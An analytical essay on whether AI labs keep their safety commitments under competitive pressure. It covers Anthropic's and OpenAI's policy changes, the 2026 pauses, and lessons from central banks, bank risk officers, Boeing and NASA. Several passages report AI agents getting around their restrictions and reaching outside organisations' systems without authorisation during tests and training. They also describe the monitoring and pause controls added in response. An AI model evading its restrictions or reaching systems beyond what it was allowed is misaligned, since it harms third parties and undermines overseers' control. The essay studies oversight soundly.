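Anthropic kept an important promise in May 2025, when it activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, although it wasn't sure its model had crossed the threshold for them. Under the policy, Anthropic had to build filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and the company says the commitment pushed it to build better ones.

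But Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In mid-May, it decided that the security standard didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. It reasoned that theft by a few employees added little to the danger at that level, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument is sensible and draws on new analysis, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic changed the standard in the same month it began applying it.

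Anthropic has said that the stricter safeguards were affordable, so they were a weaker test of whether it would keep its commitments than a pause would have been. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy before any model required one.

When OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, it stopped any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, said that people couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

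OpenAI promised in the framework to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It stopped only part of the work, so it kept the promise in full only if it had already specified those safeguards, and the 2025 framework doesn't contain them. Still, OpenAI accepted a real delay while Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its own.

OpenAI has also added requirements since then. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and asks for safety cases and stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI made these changes after the Hugging Face attack, which showed how much damage a badly contained model could do and drew regulators' attention. In terms of the worked example, the expected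 loss from an accident, h, had risen, and OpenAI became more careful even though its rivals hadn't slowed down.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting models from theft, where 11 of them got zero.

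These scores probably understate what companies do about security, because they have good reasons not to describe their defences. The scores also cover a single moment, so they can't show whether companies kept fewer promises as competition grew. But they show that a fair number of voluntary promises lead to visible action, which is easy to miss in a list of controversies.

### How much of this did competition cause?

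The table sorts the main changes by the explanation that best fits the public evidence.

| Change | Reason the lab gave | Likeliest explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge | It moved the work into wider research | Cost | Whether rivals' launches made chips harder to spare |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | A rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone | Competition | How far OpenAI would lower its safeguards |
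| Anthropic's pause pledge | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Competition, with cost and unclear tests | How much each reason counted |
| Anthropic's security standard | Insiders add little danger at this level | New information | Whether the coming deadline affected the decision |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | The rule didn't apply | Unclear wording | Whether the launch date affected OpenAI's reading |
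| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | The release was experimental | Competition or slow paperwork | Which of the two |
| Google DeepMind's and xAI's edits | No clear reason | Unknown | Whether internal practice also changed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Streamlining, though it denies disbanding the team | Reorganisation | Whether the assessments got worse |

In the open cases, timing can't show whether competition caused the change. If a rival launches an important model every two months, every date is within a month of a launch, so every change to a framework will look like a response to one. Knowing whether labs loosened their rules more often when they were behind than when they were ahead would be more informative, but there are too few cases to tell, and the clearest one, Anthropic's, happened while the company was catching up fast.

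A lab's own statement that it acted because of rivals is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Blaming competition makes a lab look better than admitting that keeping a promise would have reduced its profits, and it suggests that the lab would behave better if its rivals did. Anthropic's argument could be entirely sincere, but a less sincere company would have made the same argument.

The kind of promise also seems to matter. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop but strengthened its promises to report and to let outsiders check, which are easier to keep and must be met more often. This is roughly what the theory of reputation predicts. Two cases don't fit the pattern. Google was late with a model card, even though that promise is easy to keep, and OpenAI took on new limits on training, which are hard to keep.

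Little is known about what the safety officers wanted. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, and Heidecke defended the shorter reviews. In the other cases, the officer may have opposed the change and lost, or may have agreed with it. An officer who helps write a weaker rule has more influence than one whose objections the leaders ignore, but the published text looks the same either way.

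## When has someone inside a lab used the power to stop?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power anyone inside a lab held, but the decision lasted five days. On the 17th, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had a clear right to do this. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors didn't answer to shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

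By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

The employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing their income. Altman lost his job for five days and his board seat until March 2024. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who voted against him, lost their seats for good.

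If the directors had held firm, they would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. They had formal authority, but the employees had real authority because they could take the work elsewhere. In the worked example, an officer's refusal stood because ten researchers threatened to resign. Here many more employees threatened to resign, but they sided with the chief executive, and the board lost.

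It isn't clear that this was a safety decision. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the time, the directors gave almost no details, so employees had to decide whether to back Altman, whom they knew, without being able to assess the accusation against him.

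Dismissing a chief executive is also far more drastic than holding back a model. Few people would have resigned if the board had delayed one release by two months and published its reasons. So the episode is good evidence that a formal right can fail without support from staff and investors, but weaker evidence about how a narrow veto over releases, like the one OpenAI's safety committee now holds, would work.

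### The stops of 2026

As far as outsiders know, nobody at a frontier lab has since used a formal power to try to stop something the chief executive wanted to continue. The labs' own leaders announced the stops in 2026.

| Stop | What led to it | How long it lasted | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Agents under test reached outside systems | Two weeks | Yes |
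| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | The same incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Internal tests | Until each project met new security rules | Release began on 3 September, with limits |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Agents under test reached outside systems | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear for the evaluations |
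| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached outside systems | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Open-ended | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses the release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters fell short | Until the filters improve | Not by 30 November |
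| Anthropic delays training its next model | Its security and alignment fell short of a new standard | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

### OpenAI in August

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible and tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). It had never planned to release the model, so it lost no sales. The company said it was regularly briefing its board's safety committee on the new controls. That suggests management chose the controls and then told the committee, though the committee may have asked for more in private.

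OpenAI announced its larger pauses on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and restarted that run on 28 August.

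The restrictions on Astra came from OpenAI's separate finding on 7 August that the model might be Critical. Many projects had to wait for systems that met the stricter security rules, and safety research moved to those systems first. On 3 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations but kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

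OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Customers could still buy its existing models, so the company mostly lost time.

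One of the August changes may matter more than the pauses. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So staff don't have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it, which is a stronger position than the Safety Advisory Group has over releases. But "expects" is weaker than "requires", and outsiders don't know how often staff have stopped anything or what happened to those who did.

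### OpenAI in September

On 20 September, an agent again reached outside systems without authorisation, this time during training. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tested its defences by having AI agents attack them, and fixed the weaknesses the agents found.

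OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks people outside the company could have believed it was still holding back its most capable models when it wasn't. The day before the disclosure, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. "When we are confident" is also a condition that only OpenAI can judge. The company could have been right to restart, but outsiders had to take its word for it.

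During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's researchers had raised security concerns about the model, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

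This may be the closest public example of a safety officer's judgement stopping a launch. But Jain explained the decision without saying who had made it. She may have refused to approve the model, she may have advised Altman, who then decided, or she may have been the natural person to explain a decision that others had made. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the model since.

OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Having a new model to sell made it less expensive to hold Astra back. But Sol's release doesn't show that the concerns about Astra were insincere, because if OpenAI's tests really decide what it releases, some models should pass while others fail.

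### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached three outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

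Little is public about who asked for these stops or what the labs gave up by stopping. It is clearer who could have insisted on the delay at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Nobody could have overruled him if he wanted it, and no safety officer could have forced it on him.

Anthropic announced more stops on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on slowing AI development. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January to allow time to make the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's passage on this delay, whereas *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats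 it as a delay to a release.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei wrote "we" when he described these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer demanded them, agreed to them or just heard about them.

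Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly" and argued that six weeks of pretraining is a lot when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Reassigning that many people just for publicity would be odd.

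But investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If leaders expect investors to reward a delay, delaying is a much weaker sign of restraint. One day's share price is limited evidence, though, and some investors may have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

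Anthropic has also kept selling. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that the company had released several new models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced ones. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training. In that case, it would have delayed very little. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover. That's plausible, but it relies on an employee who knows the training schedule and would risk their job.

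The delay also came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so its leaders will evidently stop at least sometimes without a binding promise. That counts in their favour, but it doesn't show that a promise or an officer could have stopped them if they had wanted to carry on.

### Would the labs have stopped without the public incidents?

There is a reasonable case that people inside a lab would use the power to stop. The restrictions on Astra followed OpenAI's own tests, and concerns among OpenAI's researchers kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI also slowed down before it could know that its rivals would. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's pace. A lab that cared only about appearances could have published an incident report and continued training.

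OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. In September, it wrote that it had put its commitment to slow or stop "into action" after the breach. Both statements can be true, since a company may already be planning stricter rules and adopt them sooner because of a breach. But outsiders can't tell from these statements what OpenAI would have done without the breach.

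Most of the stops followed public embarrassment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all made between 21 July and 18 September, that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. Regulators and legislators were paying attention. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

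In the worked example, shipping leaves the leaders 40 better off when the rival is ahead. Suppose a public incident raises the expected loss from another accident from 40 to 90. Shipping would then leave them 10 worse off, so they would stop even without a promise or an officer. They would also stop if the expected loss stayed at 40 but rivals paused too, and the gain from shipping fell from 100 to 50. Both changes probably happened together in August and September.

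The events before the breach reflect less well on OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was getting around its restrictions. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that finding was. They fixed the immediate problem, testing resumed, and agents reached Hugging Face within days. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after its security monitoring raised an alert, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

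For about six weeks before the breach, someone at OpenAI had a finding that could have justified a stop. The finding either didn't reach the people who could have acted on it or didn't reach them in a form that made the danger clear. OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone asking for a stop and being overruled. A stronger right of refusal wouldn't have helped an officer who never heard about the finding.

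### A cleaner test

A lab's decision to stop would be much more informative if it were based on an internal finding alone, with no public incident, and made while a rival was ahead. Its leaders would then be giving up something valuable without outside pressure.

Suppose outsiders think a lab is equally likely to be careful or opportunistic. After a public incident, they expect a careful lab to stop 90% of the time and an opportunistic lab, under pressure, to stop 80% of the time. A stop then raises the probability that the lab is careful from 50% to only 53%. Without an incident and with a rival ahead, they might expect a careful lab to stop 60% of the time and an opportunistic one 5%, so a stop would raise the probability to 92%. These percentages are invented, but they show why outsiders can learn less from several stops in the autumn of 2026 than they would have learned from one stop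 in a quiet month.

Outsiders are also less likely to hear about a stop in a quiet month. If staff find a problem and leaders postpone a launch that had no announced date, outsiders see no delay. Labs may have passed this test several times without getting credit for it.

In one possible example that became public, OpenAI restricted an internal model that could work for long periods after it took actions its developers hadn't intended. OpenAI discovered the problem internally and later put the model back into use with new controls. IT Brief UK relays OpenAI's claim that the new controls caught far more of those actions when the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations. But the restriction applied to OpenAI's own use of the model, which was a smaller sacrifice than holding back a product.

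In an older case, from July 2025, OpenAI was a week away from releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, when Altman announced a delay for more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* notes that this was the second delay, and Altman cited no incident. Chinese labs led in open-weight models at the time, and one of them, Moonshot AI, had just released a strong one. OpenAI published its model on 5 August, after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the extra tests and concluded that the model didn't reach the High threshold.

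That meets the conditions about incidents and rivals fairly well. The weakness is that OpenAI delayed the model to look for a danger and hadn't said it had found one. It was also giving the model away, so a few weeks' delay lost it little revenue. And a lab that had just seen a rival's strong release might want extra time for reasons other than safety. Still, the Safety Advisory Group did work that could have blocked the launch, when very few people outside the company were asking for it.

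The GPT-6.1 Astra case is a better match on the staff's finding. They said the model fell short, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a major product. But at the time, OpenAI had paused training after an incident, and the government was watching.

Anthropic's pause on new releases probably comes closest of the 2026 cases. Its staff found that the misuse filters weren't good enough, and Anthropic held back products it could have sold. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay. But Anthropic's own models had reached outside systems that year, and the company was under pressure from people whose opinion its staff care about. Days before Anthropic listed its shares, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

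It also isn't clear that any rival was ahead. Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's earlier in the year, and OpenAI had lost weeks to its own pauses, so Anthropic could wait with less fear of falling behind. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, which made it a little less likely that OpenAI would respond by racing ahead.

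A better test may come in January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Suppose a rival has released a clearly stronger model in the meantime, there has been no new incident, and the security staff report that the weights are still too easy to steal. If Anthropic waits another six weeks and publishes that report, outsiders will have much better evidence than any the labs gave them in 2026.

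## How have internal safety officers fared in other industries?

Outsiders have not yet seen a clear case of an AI lab's safety officer refusing something the chief executive wanted. Other industries have had people in similar jobs for decades. Central bankers, bank risk officers, the Boeing employees who certify Boeing's own aircraft and NASA's safety staff have all had to restrain the people who appointed or paid them.

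### Central banks

Rogoff's argument for handing monetary policy to someone unusually averse to inflation is easier to test than most theories of delegation, because countries have given their central banks very different degrees of independence. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the central banks of 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, on their independence from government and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent.

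Alesina and Summers found that a central bank's independence from political control had no clear effect on the level or variability of growth or unemployment. In theory, countries with independent banks should have had less stable economies, because a cautious banker responds too weakly to economic shocks. If the finding carried over to AI labs, a cautious safety officer would do less harm to the business than its leaders fear.

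But 16 countries is a small sample, and a third factor may have produced both the independent banks and the low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that this factor was the financial sector's opposition to inflation. Lenders usually dislike inflation because it erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. Where they opposed it effectively, a country got both an independent central bank and low inflation. Posen concluded that making a central bank independent without that kind of political support might not lower inflation in the long run.

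The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes other weaknesses in these studies. Turning a central bank's legal features into a single score involves doubtful choices. The data also mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave quite differently. Belgium, for example, averaged about 4% inflation with a fairly dependent central bank, probably in part because it tied its currency to Germany's for much of the period.

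In a 2010 speech, Posen said that early researchers had "mistakenly emphasized legal forms". A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti supports him. They found that central banks' legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation. Argentina's central bank had a new governor almost every year, regardless of the term set by law.

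Later data are more favorable to legal independence. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, independence seems to explain the fall in inflation since the 1980s much better in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones. These countries started with higher inflation, so a reform could lower it more. The result might also mean that legal protection helps most where little else restrains the government, which would be good news for labs. The two explanations are hard to separate because many of these countries opened their markets and repaired their public finances in the same years.

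The turnover result is the most useful for judging a lab. At least three people have been OpenAI's head of preparedness since 2023. Some or all of them may have moved for good reasons, but a central bank with that record would score poorly on independence. Posen's argument also applies to labs. Even if a lab writes strong protections for its officer, it is unclear who would object if the lab ignored them.

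### Bank risk officers

A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees a bank's overall risk, and is probably the closest existing equivalent to a lab's safety officer. The bank hires and pays the officer, and makes money from the activities the officer is supposed to limit. The two best-known studies of these officers in American banks seem to contradict each other.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed companies that own banks and together held 78% of US banking assets in 2007. They scored each company's risk controls every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the company's five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern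 the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. For the typical company, this was 4.7%. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average company and one ahead of five in six) had falls about 5% smaller the following year, or about 4.4%. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13%. In 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller. These companies also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

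These are useful reductions, but modest ones. A strong risk function made the worst days somewhat less bad and came nowhere near preventing them.

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately traded options and swaps, but not of safer, older kinds such as futures. The University of Toronto calls the difference substantial in its account of the study but gives no figure.

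The abstract of *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) offers two explanations. One is that risk experts arrived aiming to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", a bank's profit per unit of risk, and the new derivatives looked good by that measure. The other is that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else had the job of worrying about risk.

Pernell told the university that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a crash. They regained it by presenting themselves as able to help banks make money. After 2000, new federal rules encouraged banks to promote their risk experts, but those who got the jobs no longer saw preventing disasters as their main task.

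Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a bank holds 10 units of derivatives and would lose 5 on each in a crisis, or 50 in total. It appoints a good risk officer, who arranges hedges that cut the loss on each unit to 3. The traders feel safer and expand to 15 units. The bank now holds 50% more derivatives, as Pernell and colleagues would expect, but would lose only 45 in a crisis, as Ellul and Yerramilli would expect. If the traders expanded to 20 units instead, the bank would lose 60, and appointing the officer would have made it riskier.

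Ellul and Yerramilli's own results fit this reading. Companies that traded more derivatives had stronger risk functions. When Ellul and Yerramilli controlled properly for company size, companies with strong risk functions before the crisis didn't hold significantly fewer derivatives or risky mortgage securities during it.

The studies also measured different things. Pernell and colleagues asked whether a bank had a chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli gave most weight to the officer's standing and the board's attention. In their sample, 40% of companies had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, so having one can't explain why some got through the crisis better than others. Over the whole period, the officer was a senior executive in only 40% of cases and among the five best-paid people in only 21%.

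Neither study settles whether the officers caused the difference. A careful bank may be more likely to hire a strong risk officer, in which case the officer is mainly a sign of the bank's character. Some evidence for this comes from 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia caused heavy losses at American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their risk functions the most, as they should have if banks learned from such losses. Their risk functions stayed weaker than other banks' over the following decade.

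To better test whether the officers reduced losses, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. One company's attitude to risk shouldn't affect what the others did. The link with smaller losses still held, which suggests that the officers helped reduce them. But companies of similar size face similar regulators and markets, so the method can't rule out every other explanation.

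When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, the smaller losses in the crisis seemed to come mainly from better oversight, while higher relative pay was associated with higher profits. So a lab might gain more from directors who understand the subject and meet often than from giving its officer a grander title. This result is fragile, though, because neither pay nor oversight had a significant effect on its own when they compared each company only with itself over the longer period.

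They also found that shareholders earned more from companies with strong risk functions during the crisis, but not in normal years. Investors may therefore not reward an AI lab for having a strong safety officer until a disaster happens, although Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay.

Some banks with formal risk oversight still failed to control a single trading desk. JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). A US Senate subcommittee later found that the London traders responsible had broken the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in four months. One breach ended when the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of the same trades, so nobody had to overrule a risk officer.

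The officer also depends on the chief executive. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* describes chief risk officers whose chief executives overrule or undercut them, and notes that outsiders generally can't tell whether an officer is any good. The magazine asked 17 large banks for interviews with their chief risk officers, and one officer agreed.

### Boeing's inspectors

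The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf. Boeing has run a unit of such employees since 2009 under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. On paper, their right to refuse is stronger than that of most safety officers at a lab, because they hold some of the regulator's legal powers. But Boeing pays them, and under the 2009 arrangement it also chose them.

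Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that the arrangement had failed in several ways.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software came on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. It also cited a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, during the aircraft's certification. Of the authorized employees who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

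The survey is about as direct a measure as any industry has produced of d, the career damage an officer expects from refusing. People had a legal right to refuse, yet more than a quarter were afraid even to mention that someone was pressuring them to agree. The survey doesn't show how many gave in. The regulator didn't always help, either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

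Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in who gets these jobs at large manufacturers and made it illegal for a company's managers to interfere with the people doing them. The law also ordered an outside review of how Boeing and others used their delegated powers. The expert panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and ran seven surveys, according to The Air Current. It reported in February 2024.

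By then Boeing had changed how it managed the unit, which the panel thought had made retaliation harder. But CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) quotes the panel's finding that the structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", including through salary decisions. Some employees told the panel that managers had treated them differently or moved them to other work after they used their FAA powers against Boeing's interest. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who check the company's aircraft still questioned whether they could raise problems safely.

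Boeing's wider system for reporting safety problems had the same weakness. According to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*, the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline usually also investigated safety reports, sometimes about their own part of the company. An employee could end up reporting a problem to the person who had caused it and who would write their next appraisal.

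The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them that September and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A year later, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

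About five years after the crashes, with a new law in force and the expert panel already at work, someone at Boeing still pressured an inspector over a delivery date. The proposed fine for all the violations was far less than the price of one aircraft. But the FAA discovered the pressure, cited it as a violation and acted on it. At an AI lab, similar pressure would probably never become public.

The FAA can also impose much harsher penalties than fines. It took away Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors issued the certificates until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of them. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA also limited how many Boeing could build each month. These measures were a serious loss to Boeing, which gave the company a reason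 other than goodwill to treat its inspectors better.

### NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers saw the strike on film and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

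Safety staff had attended the meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the foam, but the Board found that they went along with the analysis without challenging it. One reason was that the shuttle programme paid for most of the safety work on the shuttle. Safety staff relied for their budget on the managers of the programme they were judging, and they couldn't afford much analysis of their own. The Board thought that under these conditions, pressure over cost and schedule could influence them without anyone intending it.

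Engineers who worried about the wing also had to show that it was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was that somebody had to show it was safe. They couldn't do that without pictures, and managers saw no reason to get pictures without better evidence.

NASA had already seen foam come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable images. The original design didn't allow for this, but every shuttle had come home, so managers gradually came to treat the damage as routine maintenance.

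After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission criticized the silence of NASA's safety staff, and NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters. That office didn't control the budgets of the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, so 17 years later the Board found many of the same weaknesses.

The Board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements. Programme managers would still run the programme, but only the authority could grant exceptions to those requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the safety office at headquarters to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

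NASA created a version of this role and later spread it across its centres. It was publicly tested in June 2006, when both the chief engineer and the head of safety advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until they were rescued. He also worried that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into too little time. The two officials kept their objections on the record but didn't appeal, because they accepted that the crew could take refuge on the station.

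Discovery flew safely that July, but this is little evidence of who was right. Even with a one-in-fifty chance of losing the shuttle, it would have come home 98% of the time. The process had improved since 2003 in that senior people refused openly, the administrator had to take personal responsibility for going ahead, and the public learned his reasons before the launch. This resembles the costly override in Lohmann's model. One of Griffin's reasons was the schedule. The other, that the station limited the harm to the crew, was new in the relevant sense.

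### What carries over to AI labs

Boeing and NASA officials work to written standards, so an inspector who refuses approval can name the requirement an aircraft doesn't meet. Monthly inflation figures show a central banker's results. An AI lab's safety officer often has to argue about whether a test measures the danger at all, and if the lab waits and nothing bad happens, nobody learns whether the officer was right. This uncertainty makes it easier to wear the officer down or replace the test, as JPMorgan did with its risk model.

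The Columbia disaster shows that a familiar problem can be dangerous because people have got used to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far tightened their controls after their agents reached other organisations' systems. If such escapes continue for years and mostly do little damage, the staff who watch for them may come to accept them as routine, as NASA did with foam strikes.

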